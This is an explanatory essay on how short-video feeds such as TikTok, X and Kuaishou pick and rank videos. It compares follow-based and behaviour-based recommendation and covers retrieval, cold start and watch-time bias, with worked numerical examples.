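# Interest-Graph and Social-Graph Recommendation: How Short-Video Feeds Infer Preferences and What Users Can Control

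## Two ways to fill a feed: who you follow and what you watch

A feed is the scrolling stream of posts or videos that a social-media app shows a user. Any large app holds far more material than one person could look at, so it needs a way to choose what to show. For years users did much of the choosing themselves by adding friends and following accounts. Short-video apps instead use a statistical model to predict what each person will watch, mostly from what that person has watched before, and fill the feed with those videos. The best-known example is the *For You feed*, TikTok's main screen.

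The *social graph* is the record of who has friended or followed whom on a platform. Users create these connections themselves, and each one either exists or doesn't. The *interest graph* is a platform's estimate of which topics, styles and items each person responds to, whoever made them. Its connections are generated by a model, vary in strength, and change as people keep watching.

An app that runs on the social graph collects recent posts from the accounts a user follows and orders them. For example, Dana, a nurse, follows 150 accounts, including relatives, people from work, a bicycle shop and a couple of comedians. When she opens the app, she sees her cousin's new kitchen, a colleague's complaint about parking, a sale on tyres, and a political clip shared by an old school friend. Everything in her feed was posted or shared by an account she chose to follow, so if she followed nobody,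 it would be empty.

On an interest-graph app, Dana's feed that same evening opens with a video of a stranger scrubbing rust off a frying pan. She watches to the end and lets it play again. She swipes away the next video, a dance clip, after a second, then half-watches a recipe and sits through a long video about sharpening chisels. By half past nine the feed includes a lot of tool restoration, and she knows none of the people on screen. Her cousin's kitchen appears only if the model predicts that she would watch it.

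Dana pressed nothing in that half hour, but her watching and swiping were *implicit signals*, behaviour that the platform treats as evidence of preference even though she didn't mean it that way. Following the bicycle shop was an *explicit signal*, an action a user takes deliberately to state a preference, such as liking a video. Platforms call measured responses of both kinds *engagement*, including watch time, completions, likes, comments and shares.

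### From friends' posts to strangers' videos

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes three ways a post can spread. In the subscription model, a post reaches only its author's subscribers. Facebook and Twitter began this way, since neither had a reshare button in the 2000s. Resharing created the network model, in which followers pass a post on to their own followers, so it can reach people far removed from its author. In the algorithmic model, a post goes to whoever the algorithm predicts will engage with it, whether or not they have any connection to the author. A creator's follower count then does little to spread their next post, which makes an audience much harder to keep.

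Algorithmic ranking is older than the algorithmic model and easily confused with it. By 2010 Facebook was ordering friends' posts with a formula called EdgeRank, which favored posts from people the user was closer to, certain types of item (photos above text, for instance), and newer posts. Engineers set the values in the formula by hand until machine learning replaced them. Twitter added a ranked feed in 2016. The order mattered because people rarely reach the bottom of their feeds. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in theirs. But this kind of ranking only rearranges posts that the social graph has already let in, whereas TikTok changed which posts could enter the feed.

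In *TikTok and the Sorting Hat* (2020), Eugene Wei, a technology writer who had worked at the streaming service Hulu, explains how that came about. He starts with Musical.ly, a lip-synching app that two founders in Shanghai launched in 2014. It caught on with American teenage girls, but its growth stalled once most of them were using it. The Chinese company ByteDance, which already ran a news app that chose stories by algorithm, had copied Musical.ly in China under the name Douyin. It bought Musical.ly, renamed it TikTok and connected it to its own recommender. Friends at the company told Wei that time spent in the app doubled, and people who had seen the data before and after persuaded him that the increase was real. This is hearsay, and ByteDance was also spending enormous sums on advertising, so we can't tell from this account how much of TikTok's growth the recommender caused.

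TikTok reached the United States in 2018. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, responded with Reels, a stream of short recommended videos, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021. YouTube added Shorts. In an antitrust ruling, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans now spend 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Some of the remaining 93% on Instagram goes to accounts that people follow but aren't friends with, such as newspapers and footballers. But Americans spend most of their Instagram time on Reels, which the court describes as entirely "unconnected", Meta's word for content from accounts that the user has neither friended nor followed.

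The percentages come from Meta's own exhibits and supported its defence that it competes with TikTok. The court still accepted them after a trial of more than six weeks, and the trend is hard to dispute. Between early 2023 and January 2025, the share of Instagram time that went to friends' content fell by more than a third, while the share for Reels more than tripled. In October 2026, Instagram was testing a setting that opens the app directly to Reels (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram tests option to open to Reels*).

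### The follow as a stand-in for interest

Wei argues that a platform built on friendships would give them up as the basis of its feed because they were never the right basis for entertainment. People followed accounts, and the app assumed that they would enjoy most of what those accounts posted. Wei calls this use of the social graph to build an interest-based network "a sort of approximation, a hack".

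The approximation goes wrong because following someone brings all of their posts, including those on subjects that don't interest the follower. Someone may like a writer's posts about Apple but have no use for the same writer's posts about baseball. The problem gets worse as the network grows. A Facebook user who began with classmates later adds colleagues, parents and someone they met at a wedding reception, and the average post becomes less relevant to the user's interests. Wei argues in a later essay, *And You Will Know Us by the Company We Keep*, that users mostly don't remove these connections because unfollowing someone they may run into is awkward. So the graph grows and seldom shrinks. Wei sees algorithmic ranking as a "band-aid" because it can push dull posts down but still has to choose among posts from the wrong graph. Wei's example of the damage is Pinterest, whose early users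 were disproportionately women. Men who joined saw a flood of pins from women they knew, concluded that the site was not for them, and left.

TikTok can recommend videos before a user follows anyone, and because the videos are short, each minute of viewing yields many reactions to learn from. This also changes the *cold start*, the problem of recommending to a new user, or recommending a new video, with little or no history. TikTok can start by showing new users popular videos and learning from their reactions, while an app built on follows has to press them to import their phone contacts before it has anything to show.

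I think Wei's argument is right about entertainment but incomplete about the rest. Someone may spend less time on a photo of a friend's baby than on a video of a frying pan and still care more about the photo. Facebook's engineers seem to have thought so. In 2018 they introduced a score for "meaningful social interactions" that adjusted predicted engagement by how close the user was to the poster. Narayanan reads this as a deliberate choice to favor friends and family, giving up some short-term engagement for long-term satisfaction that the algorithm could not measure. According to the court's history of Meta's apps, friend lists had gone stale, as Wei would expect, but people had also stopped posting publicly and moved to private messages and group chats. Meta was running short of friends' posts to show, a problem that even a perfect social graph would not have solved.

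### What happens when the app opens

The large platforms now build their feeds in much the same sequence. *Candidate retrieval* comes first and cuts millions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand. It has to be fast, so it often works by comparing *embeddings*: an embedding is a list of learned numbers standing for a user or a video, and training adjusts the numbers so that closeness between two lists predicts a good match. *Ranking* then examines each candidate more carefully. A model predicts how likely the user is to like it, share it, finish it, skip it and so on, and the system combines these predictions into one score. X (2026), in the published code for the For You feed of the platform that used to be Twitter, gives the formula as

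$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

where $P(\text{action}_i)$ is the predicted probability of a given response and $w_i$ is the weight that the platform attaches to it. Likes and reposts carry positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The app sorts the candidates by score, applies some rules about variety and safety, and shows the top of the list. Whatever the user does next becomes data for the following round.

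TikTok has described its own version twice. The first description was a blog post that Tubefilter (2020) covered in June of that year, and TikTok (2023) has the text under a later date. It lists three groups of inputs, which are the user's interactions (likes, shares, follows, comments, the user's own videos), information about the video (captions, sounds, hashtags), and device and account settings such as language and country. TikTok says it gives the settings less weight because users don't actively express them as preferences. It treats finishing a longer video as a strong indicator of interest, and being in the same country as the video's creator as a weak one. Neither a creator's follower count nor the success of their earlier videos is a direct factor, although accounts with many followers tend to get more views anyway. New users can pick categories such as pets or travel, and if they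 don't, they get a general feed of popular videos.

The company's undated introduction to the system describes the steps more explicitly. TikTok retrieves eligible videos, predicts how the user will respond to them, ranks the videos by a score that combines these predictions, and replaces top videos that are too similar, for example because they use the same sound. If Dana and a stranger engaged with the same two videos, the system may predict that she will engage with a third video from the stranger's history. The introduction also lists the accounts a user follows as an input, so TikTok uses the social graph too.

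The 2020 text also describes what engineers call *exploration*, which means showing items with hard-to-predict appeal in order to learn how the user responds, rather than exploiting existing predictions. TikTok says occasional off-topic videos are meant to widen the user's experience and also help it gauge what is popular with broader audiences.

Neither document gives any weights, so they establish only which signals TikTok uses and roughly how two or three of them compare. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 audit by Boeker and Urman in which following accounts and watch time had the greatest influence on the feed. That result complicates the usual picture of a feed based on watching alone. It suggests that a follow is still a powerful signal on TikTok, though it no longer guarantees that the account's next video will appear.

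### Ends of a range

No big platform relies entirely on who users follow or entirely on what they watch. TikTok lets people follow accounts and message each other, and it encourages them to import their phone contacts and their Facebook and Instagram friends, which it uses to suggest accounts to follow. Even so, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that users spend more than 70% of their time in the app on the For You feed. YouTube combines subscriptions with recommendations but relies much more on recommendations. Facebook's main feed mixes posts from friends, followed accounts and strangers. X uses one model to rank recent posts from accounts the user follows together with posts that a similarity search finds across the whole site.

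Instagram describes its main feed as a mixture of followed accounts, recommended accounts and ads, and runs separate algorithms for Feed, Stories, Explore, Reels and search. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* says users can still choose the older arrangement through the "Following" option, which shows only followed accounts, newest first. This is a *non-profiling feed*, meaning that it is ordered without using a profile of the individual user. Other non-profiling feeds sort by popularity or place. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in the antitrust trial that Instagram had moved towards strangers' videos while TikTok added social features, and that "we have met in the middle, so to speak".

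Most people scroll through a blend of social-graph and interest-graph recommendations. The two differ most in what a user can do about them. Dana can open the list of accounts she follows and remove the bicycle shop, and a feed that shows only followed accounts will then stop showing the shop's own posts. Her interest in rusty tools isn't on any such list. It is a hidden estimate, inferred from behaviour she may not remember and spread across the unlabelled numbers of an embedding. Kaplan and colleagues similarly write that where a platform relies on explicit signals, people who have lost interest in a topic can unfollow the accounts that post about it, whereas on TikTok both the right action and its effect are less clear. Pressing TikTok's "Not Interested" button gives the model one more piece of evidence rather than deleting an entry from a list.

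Outsiders can't read the estimate either, so they have to infer it from what the feed shows. Some run *sock-puppet audits*, in which automated accounts follow a script and researchers record what the platform shows those accounts. Others rely on *data donation*, in which real users obtain their own records from the platform and give them to researchers.

If Wei is right that people rarely unfollow accounts, many follow lists record choices their owners would no longer make, while inferred interests fade or shift without the user updating anything. Dana may well enjoy the model's picks more than a feed built from her neglected list. The list still has an advantage, because she can check it and predict what removing a name will do.

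## How a feed finds candidate videos with and without a social graph

A ranking model can only order the videos that candidate retrieval has found, so if retrieval misses the one Dana would have enjoyed most, no later stage can recover it. Large platforms often add a rough pre-ranking stage between retrieval and ranking. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, points out that the quality of each stage limits how well the next can perform.

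Kuaishou receives more than 400,000 requests a second at peak times and has less than half a second to answer each one, according to *OneRec Technical Report* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025). It therefore can't run a large model over billions of videos every time somebody opens the app. A social-graph app avoids the problem by considering only accounts close to the user in the graph, while an interest-graph app compares embeddings.

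### Starting from the follow list

A feed with a social graph finds candidates mostly by looking up recent posts from the accounts a user follows. X uses a component called Thunder, which keeps recent posts from all users in memory, filed by author, and can return those from followed accounts in less than a millisecond. The app then drops posts that are too old or that the user has already seen. If the 150 accounts Dana follows each post twice a day, a two-day window gives her 600 candidates, and she could trace each one to an account she follows.

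Many of those 600 will be dull, so social-graph apps add posts that followed accounts have reshared. They can also collect posts from friends of friends, meaning the accounts followed by the people Dana follows. If each of the 150 follows 150 others, this step reaches up to 22,500 accounts and 90,000 posts in two days. The app can simply count connections to narrow these down, ranking a post reshared by eight of the accounts Dana follows above a post reshared by one.

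This method can't find an audience for an author without followers until someone better connected finds the post some other way. It also can't use Dana's taste for rusty tools unless someone near her in the graph shares it.

### Placing videos by who watches them

*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu et al., 2025) describes the standard alternative. A model gives every user and every video an embedding, which is a list of numbers, then scores each user-video pair and keeps the highest-scoring videos. The score is often the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results.

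Two numbers per list are enough to show how this works. Suppose that Ana's embedding is (1, 0), Ben's is (0, 1), and four new videos all start at (0, 0). The model converts a score $s$ into a predicted probability of finishing the video, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, so a score of 0 means a probability of 0.5. After each viewing, training moves the video's embedding $v$ according to the viewer's embedding $u$:

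$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{old}} + (y - p)\,u$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the viewer finished the video and 0 if they skipped it. Ana finishes the frying pan video, which moves its embedding by 0.5 × (1, 0) to (0.5, 0). Ben skips it, which moves the embedding by −0.5 × (0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5). Real systems take much smaller steps and adjust the viewers' embeddings too, but they move the video's embedding in the same direction.

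Now Sam installs the app, follows nobody, and finishes the frying pan video. Sam's embedding also started at (0, 0), and the same rule moves it by 0.5 × (0.5, −0.5) to (0.25, −0.25). The app can then score the other three videos for Sam:

| Video | Ana | Ben | Video's embedding | Score for Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rusty frying pan | finished | skipped | (0.5, −0.5) | already watched |
| Sharpening chisels | finished | skipped | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 |
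| Recipe | finished | finished | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| Dance clip | skipped | finished | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.25 |

The feed shows Sam the chisel video, which is a sensible match. The model placed the two videos together because one person finished both and another skipped both. It has no category for tools, and nobody labeled either video as being about them. Ana's viewing determined what Sam sees next, even though Sam has never heard of her.

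Two videos are close in this sense when they share an audience, even if their subjects differ somewhat. When Zhou and colleagues checked which videos Kuaishou's co-watching embeddings treated as similar, a video about floral art brought up painting videos. Embeddings made only from video content had a different flaw. They matched videos on superficial details, such as fruit or wine in the picture. Kuaishou's engineers now combine co-watching and content information.

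The dot product suits retrieval because the app can calculate the videos' embeddings in advance. When someone opens the app, the only embedding left to calculate is that person's. X calls its version a two-tower model. One network turns a user's features and engagement history into an embedding, another turns each post into one, and the model combines the two only by taking their dot product.

Comparing it with every video would still take too long, so platforms use an approximate search. ByteDance's Chinese app Douyin uses a method called HNSW (Lan, Huo and colleagues, 2025, *Next-User Retrieval*). HNSW links each item in the index to some of its near neighbours. A search starts at one item, moves to a linked item that is a better match, and repeats this until none is better. It may miss the best match, but it examines only a tiny part of the collection.

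As on TikTok, follows can still help the system represent a user's interests. *AdaF2M2* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), another ByteDance paper, lists user features common in the industry, including sequences of what a person has liked, finished, commented on, shared, followed and clicked.

### X's published hybrid

X's published code uses both kinds of retrieval. X first released the code on 20 January 2026, ten days after its owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish the algorithm and to do so again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X's January documentation calls Thunder's posts *in-network* and the posts that the two-tower model, Phoenix, finds elsewhere on the site *out-of-network*. Before ranking posts from both sources together, X removes those by authors the user has blocked or muted and those containing words the user has muted.

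A much fuller release followed on 13 August, with the settings X uses in production and another out-of-network source, SimClusters. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report for the Russian technology site SecurityLab, explains that X multiplies the score of an out-of-network post by 0.75, so a stranger's post has to score a third higher than a followed account's post to rank equally. Following an account also matters for some posts that X has labelled as spam or sexual content, which stay available to the author's followers but don't reach strangers through recommendations.

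The August code also contains the weights for the ranking formula. A predicted like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a link to the post 20, pressing "Not interested" −43.2, and reporting the post −234. The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not by the number of people who have taken it. Some readers misread the weights to mean that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a correction the next day. A report is also, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

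X keeps changing these values. Peter Mick, a user who reviews each release with the help of AI, found in early December that "Not interested" was at −55.72 and a like was at 0.708 (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). Relative to a like, the penalty had fallen slightly since August, from 86 times to 79 times, although the number itself was much larger.

*Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, questions how much clarity a partial release can bring. The code does show where candidates come from and how the matching works. But X supplies synthetic data and scaled-down models for outsiders to run, so researchers can't use them to reproduce the candidates a real person received at a given time.

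### A first audience for a new upload

In the example with Ana and Ben, the videos got their positions from being watched. A video uploaded a minute ago has no viewers, so it has no useful position. A social-graph app shows it first to the creator's followers. An unknown creator has no followers, so an interest-graph app has to choose some strangers to try the video on.

For a new video, the app at first has only descriptive information, such as theme and category. Models tend to use this information badly, according to Zhu and colleagues, because as few as 5% of users or videos can account for more than 80% of the training data. For those users and videos, the model learns most from their identity and neglects the descriptive features that newcomers depend on. Zhu and colleagues therefore hide a random selection of features during training, so that the model learns to predict from the rest.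 Combined with a component that reweights features for new and established users and videos, this raised active days by 1.37% and time in the app by 1.89% over several rounds of tests. Those figures cover all users and videos, so they don't measure how much new uploads gained.

Once a few people have reacted to a new video, the app can look for more people like them. Next-User Retrieval, which Lan and colleagues built for Douyin, does this by predicting who will interact with the video next. For each new video, it stores up to 50 users who have liked it or commented on it, in order. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, takes that sequence along with the video's ID and category and produces an embedding for the user most likely to interact next. When someone opens Douyin, the system uses HNSW to search for new videos whose predicted next user resembles that person.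 If nobody has interacted with a video yet, the model predicts the first user from the video's features alone.

Training pulls the predicted user towards the person who did interact next and pushes it away from randomly chosen users. It also makes use of people who saw the video and didn't react. The engineers chose likes and comments as the signal because creators can see them, and they hoped that early feedback would keep creators posting. They tested several versions on 10% of users for at least a week:

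| Version | Daily active users | Publications | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | +0.0142% | +0.1144% | +7.05% |
| Half as many stored users | +0.0083% | +0.1144% | +7.45% |
| Without the video's features | +0.0060% | +0.0599% | +2.40% |
| Traditional lookalike method | not significant | not significant | −3.18% |

The columns measure different things. Daily active users are people who open Douyin, and with more than 600 million of them, 0.0142% would be about 85,000 people. Publications are the videos that creators post. Interactions cover only the feedback creators get while their videos are in the cold-start stage, so the 7% doesn't mean 7% more engagement across Douyin. The shorter version matched the full one on publications and beat it on interactions, so the tiny difference in daily users is the only online result that favours storing all 50. The stated aim was to keep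 creators in the long run, but a test of about a week can't show whether they stayed.

Google engineers approached the same problem by asking which viewers to leave out. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, worked on a large short-video system that already had a separate process for trying out new videos. That process chose the best new videos for each user. The engineers argue that this can give a video the wrong first audience, because the best available video for one person may suit somebody else much better. They added a filter that compares a user's predicted satisfaction $p$ with the video's record so far and withholds the video if

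$$p < \mu - 2\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the video's estimated satisfaction rate and $\sigma$ measures the uncertainty in that estimate. Both come from a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of a rate that narrows as evidence accumulates. With $N_+$ satisfied responses from $N$ showings, and two starting values $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$, the estimate is

$$\mu = \frac{\alpha_0 + N_+}{\alpha_0 + \beta_0 + N}$$

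Suppose both starting values are 1. A video that satisfied 4 of its first 8 viewers has an estimated rate of 0.5 and an uncertainty of about 0.15, so the cutoff is about 0.20. Once it has satisfied 49 of 98 viewers in total, the estimate is still 0.5, but the uncertainty falls to about 0.05 and the cutoff rises to about 0.40. A user with a predicted satisfaction of 0.35 could therefore be shown the video early on but not later.

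In a live experiment, the filter reduced showings of new videos by 20%, while the stock of videos that the main system could recommend grew by 10%. Two measures of user satisfaction rose by 50% and 40%. Some of that gain follows directly from the filter's design, since it removes showings that the model predicted would go badly. The growth in the stock of videos is more impressive because it happened with fewer trials.

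X uses a blunter method, and its August code moves some posts with few views up to around 15th or 16th place in a feed. Antipov found limits of 1,000 showings, 1,000 followers and 24 hours since posting, though some of the settings depend on the experimental group. By December, Mick described a limit of 50,000 followers and a new requirement that the viewer read the post's language.

### Generating a video's code instead of searching

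All of these systems start with a large collection and narrow it down. A *generative recommender* instead produces the identifier of a video to show, much as a language model produces the next word of a sentence. Kuaishou designed its version, OneRec, to replace separate retrieval and ranking models with a single model.

First, each video needs an identifier that the model can learn to generate. Zhou and colleagues turn a video's caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five frames into an embedding, trained so that videos with similar audiences are close together. They group the embeddings into clusters, 8,192 of them in one version, and record each video's cluster number. They then subtract each cluster's centre from the embeddings in it, cluster the remainders, and repeat this once more. The three cluster numbers form the video's code, running from a broad category to finer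 distinctions. A new chisel video can get its code before anyone has watched it, and it may share the first number with videos the model has already learned a lot about.

OneRec makes a recommendation from the user's last 20 interactions, 256 videos that the user responded to strongly, and a compressed history of up to 100,000 more. It predicts the three numbers of a code in order, basing each on the ones before it.

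The version that Deng and colleagues described in February 2025 generated five to ten videos at once and raised watch time by 1.6%. The later technical report describes a model that generates videos individually and is trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a separate *reward model* scores the generated videos and high-scoring ones become more likely. The engineers added this step because a model trained only on past viewing imitates the old recommender, which chose everything that people had the chance to watch. A side effect at first was that more than half of the codes the model wrote matched no video. This was possible because three numbers with 8,192 possible values each allow about 550 billion codes, many more than there are videos. Adding a reward for valid codes raised the valid share to 95%.

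Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5% of traffic in its main app and in a second app, Kuaishou Lite. The headline result was that people spent 0.54% more time in the first app and 1.24% more in the second. Those figures depend a good deal on what was tested and what it was compared with:

| Change in time spent in the app | Kuaishou | Kuaishou Lite |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec alone, against the existing system | +0.01% | +0.06% |
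| OneRec with reward-model selection, against the existing system | +0.54% | +1.24% |
| OneRec with reward-model selection, against live results only | +0.20% | +0.55% |

Kuaishou counts a change of 0.1% as significant, and by that standard the generator alone only matched the old system on time spent. It did worse on likes, follows and comments in both apps. The gains appeared when the reward model picked from the videos OneRec generated. This selection is still a form of ranking, so the successful version merged the two stages less completely than the design suggests.

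When traffic was heavy, Kuaishou's old system filled some feeds with leftover recommendations from earlier requests, and OneRec replaced only those stale results. Kuaishou therefore also compared OneRec with a control group in which the old system made fresh recommendations every time, and more than half of OneRec's advantage disappeared. In Kuaishou Lite, people with OneRec spent more time in the app than this control group, but likes were 1.71% lower.

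Lower cost is a stronger argument for the new design. Zhou and colleagues report that OneRec costs 10.6% as much to operate as the traditional system, and by the time of their report it was handling about a quarter of requests in the two main feeds. X's August 2026 code, by contrast, still had separate retrieval and ranking.

The Kuaishou engineers also noticed that, without filtering, OneRec showed many more videos from content farms that repackage other people's viral clips. They lowered the reward for such videos once the videos exceeded a set share of recommendations. Exposure to them fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app held steady.

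## What a few seconds of watching tells the system

Dana's next video is a 30-second clip about restoring an axe. She swipes away after 27 seconds. The app records how long she watched, how long the video was, and details such as the time and her device. Before a model can learn from that record, the platform has to turn it into a *label*, the value that the model tries to predict. The example with Ana and Ben used the simplest kind of label, 1 for a finished video and 0 for a skipped one. That rule doesn't clearly cover Dana's view, which ended three seconds before the video did.

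Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Scalar*, sort views into four types by *watch ratio*, which is the time watched divided by the length of the video:

| Label | Watch ratio | Time watched of a 30-second video |
|---|---|---|
| Early exit | below 0.3 | under 9 seconds |
| Partial view | 0.3 to just under 0.9 | 9 to just under 27 seconds |
| Completion | 0.9 to 1.1 | 27 to 33 seconds |
| Overplay | above 1.1 | more than 33 seconds |

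Dana's ratio is exactly 0.9, so her view counts as a completion. If she had swiped a second earlier, it would have counted as a partial view. The researchers set these cutoffs before training, and other teams use different ones.

A ranking model usually trains on several labels from the same view. Dana's view supplies 27 seconds of watch time, a completion, and no like, share or comment. The missing like is weak evidence against the video, since people often enjoy things without pressing a button. A missing survey answer isn't evidence if the app never showed the question. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for YouTube Shorts that skips missing survey answers during training instead of counting them as negative.

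Watch time has no such gaps, because the system records it for every video that reaches the screen, even if it is close to zero. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou's users generate tens of billions of watch and interaction records a day. In the records that *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analyzes, 21% of interactions had no watch time, while others lasted longer than the video.

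Deliberate responses are much rarer than views. The existing YouTube Shorts model scored 0.0038 on a test of how well it picked out the views that ended in a dislike. Random guessing would score about the share of views that ended in one, so that share was probably below four in a thousand. Follows are also limited because Dana can follow a toolmaker only once but can watch a hundred of the toolmaker's videos.

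### One video at a time

If Dana pauses for four seconds in a scrolling feed with two posts on screen, the app can time the pause but can't tell which post she was reading. On TikTok, one video fills the screen and starts by itself, so whatever she does before the next swipe is a response to that video. Wei (2020), in *Seeing Like an Algorithm*, argues that this layout explains much of the recommender's accuracy. The layout prevents users from skimming several posts at a glance, but it gives the model cleaner data.

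The full-screen layout is especially useful for detecting boredom, because a quick swipe away is evidence about that particular video. Apps built around friends mostly offer positive buttons such as the like, and a user tired of a colleague's posts will probably just scroll past. The app may detect that this person opens it less often, but not which posts caused the change.

Scrolling feeds have since made more use of viewing time. In 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* reported that Twitter apparently didn't use predictions of whether someone would pause on a tweet. X's 2026 code does include predicted viewing time, with a weight of 0.004 per second, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* also lists the time someone has spent viewing a post on a phone as a signal. These feeds still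 have to estimate which of the posts on the screen held the user's attention.

Autoplay also deprives the model of clicks. When someone picks one video from a page of thumbnails, the click is evidence of interest before the video starts. An older YouTube method relied on this, treating clicked videos as positive examples, weighted by watch time, and unclicked ones as negative. In a full-screen feed every video plays, so there are no unclicked videos. When Kuaishou's engineers adapted the method for comparison, they had to set an artificial threshold, counting a view as positive if it was longer than 60% of all views. A full-screen feed makes it clear which video Dana was responding to, but she didn't choose that video from a set of alternatives.

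### Longer videos collect more seconds

Watch time favors long videos because one play of a 60-second video can last six times as long as one play of a 10-second clip. This distortion is called *duration bias*. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 20 billion views on Kuaishou and found that watch time rose with video length. A feed that ranks videos by predicted watch time can therefore place a long video above a short one that suits the viewer better.

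Zhan and colleagues also tracked Kuaishou's *impressions*, the times the app showed a video to someone, over 11 months. Impressions shifted progressively towards longer videos, which the engineers attribute to the platform's goal of increasing watch time. They withheld the absolute numbers, and the chart alone can't rule out that creators were also uploading longer videos. But the mechanism they describe is plausible and reinforces itself, because videos that the app shows more often supply more of the next model's training data.

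In *DVR*, Zheng, Yi and colleagues (2022) found an even starker result in data from WeChat Channels, a Chinese short-video service. They trained seven standard models to predict watch time and added up how long people had watched each model's top picks. Random picks totaled 117 seconds, and the longest videos totaled 203. Six of the trained models scored between 202 and 206, so they had learned little that was more useful for this measure than video length. The seventh scored 158. The trained models also each picked between 3,515 and 3,568 videos that viewers left within two seconds, nearly as many as random selection did (3,850).

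Creators were also affected. Zheng and colleagues split them into two equal groups by average video length, and a model trained on watch time gave the group with longer videos more than 80% of recommendations.

Using completion rate instead of seconds replaces a bias toward long videos with a bias toward short ones, which are easier to finish. Suppose Dana watches 9 seconds of a 10-second clip and 15 seconds of a 60-second video. She would appear to prefer the longer video if the system compared seconds, but the clip if it compared completion rates (90% to 25%). Neither measure accounts for how long people usually watch videos of each length.

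### Comparing views of similar videos

Zhan and colleagues built that comparison into Kuaishou's model. Their method has four steps:

1. Sort past views by video length and divide them into equally large groups.
2. Replace each watch time with its *quantile*, the share of views in the same group that were no longer than this one.
3. Train a single model on all the groups to predict the quantile for a given user and video.
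4. Convert the predicted quantile back into seconds, using the watch times in that video's group.

If $\Phi_k(w)$ is the share of views in group $k$ that lasted $w$ seconds or less, and $h(u,v)$ is the quantile the model predicts for user $u$ and video $v$, the last step is

$$\hat{w} = \Phi_k^{-1}(h(u,v))$$

Here is how Dana's two views compare if each group contains ten earlier views. The numbers are invented:

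| | 10-second clip | 60-second video |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's watch time | 9 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Completion rate | 90% | 25% |
| Earlier views of similar videos, in seconds | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 10, 14, 20 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13, 14, 43, 60 |
| Quantile | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Watch-time gain | 0.18 | −0.05 |

Dana watched the long video for longer than eight of the ten earlier viewers did, and the clip for longer than six of ten. By this measure, her 15 seconds on the long video are the better sign of interest, even though she missed three quarters of it.

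Converting the quantile back into seconds makes length affect the ranking again. If the model predicted a quantile of 0.8 for both videos, the clip would get 10 seconds and the long video 14, and a feed that ranks by seconds would put the long video first. Zhan and colleagues intended this, because they regard the extra time people spend on long videos as a natural effect that a prediction should include. They wanted only to stop length from distorting what the model learns about interest. The method makes watch-time predictions more accurate, but it doesn't stop the feed from favoring longer videos.

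The method worked best with about 30 groups. With more, each group contained too few views to give a reliable comparison. In a 24-hour live test, people who got the new model spent 0.746% more time watching than people who got one that predicted seconds directly. That is a large gain for Kuaishou, where a typical improvement is around 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments didn't change significantly, so the test doesn't show that people liked what they watched any better.

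The last row of the table shows *watch-time gain*, which Zheng and colleagues proposed the same year. It measures how far a view is above or below the average for videos of similar length:

$$\text{WTG} = \frac{\text{watch time} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average watch time for videos of similar length and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the watch times vary. In the invented data, the average is 8 seconds for the short videos and 16 for the long ones. Dana's 9 seconds on the clip are slightly above average and her 15 seconds on the long video are slightly below, so watch-time gain ranks the clip first, the reverse of the quantile's order.

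The disagreement comes from the two people who watched long videos for 43 and 60 seconds. They raise the average a lot but count as only two views out of ten in the quantile. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) describes a similar shape in real watch times, with many views close to zero and a few very long ones. Even after correcting for length, engineers still have to decide how much a few enthusiasts should count.

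Kuaishou later adopted a method, described in *Tree based Progressive Regression Model for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-video Recommendation* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023), that predicts watch time through a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The model might first estimate the chance that Dana will get past the halfway point, then the chance that she will get past three quarters if she does, and so on. It multiplies the probabilities along each branch to get the probability of each range of watch times, then uses these to calculate an average and a measure of uncertainty. Training penalizes uncertainty because ranking favors the highest predictions, so a large overestimate can put a poor video at the top. The method raised watch time by more than 0.2% and significantly reduced negative feedback.

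### Predicting more than an average

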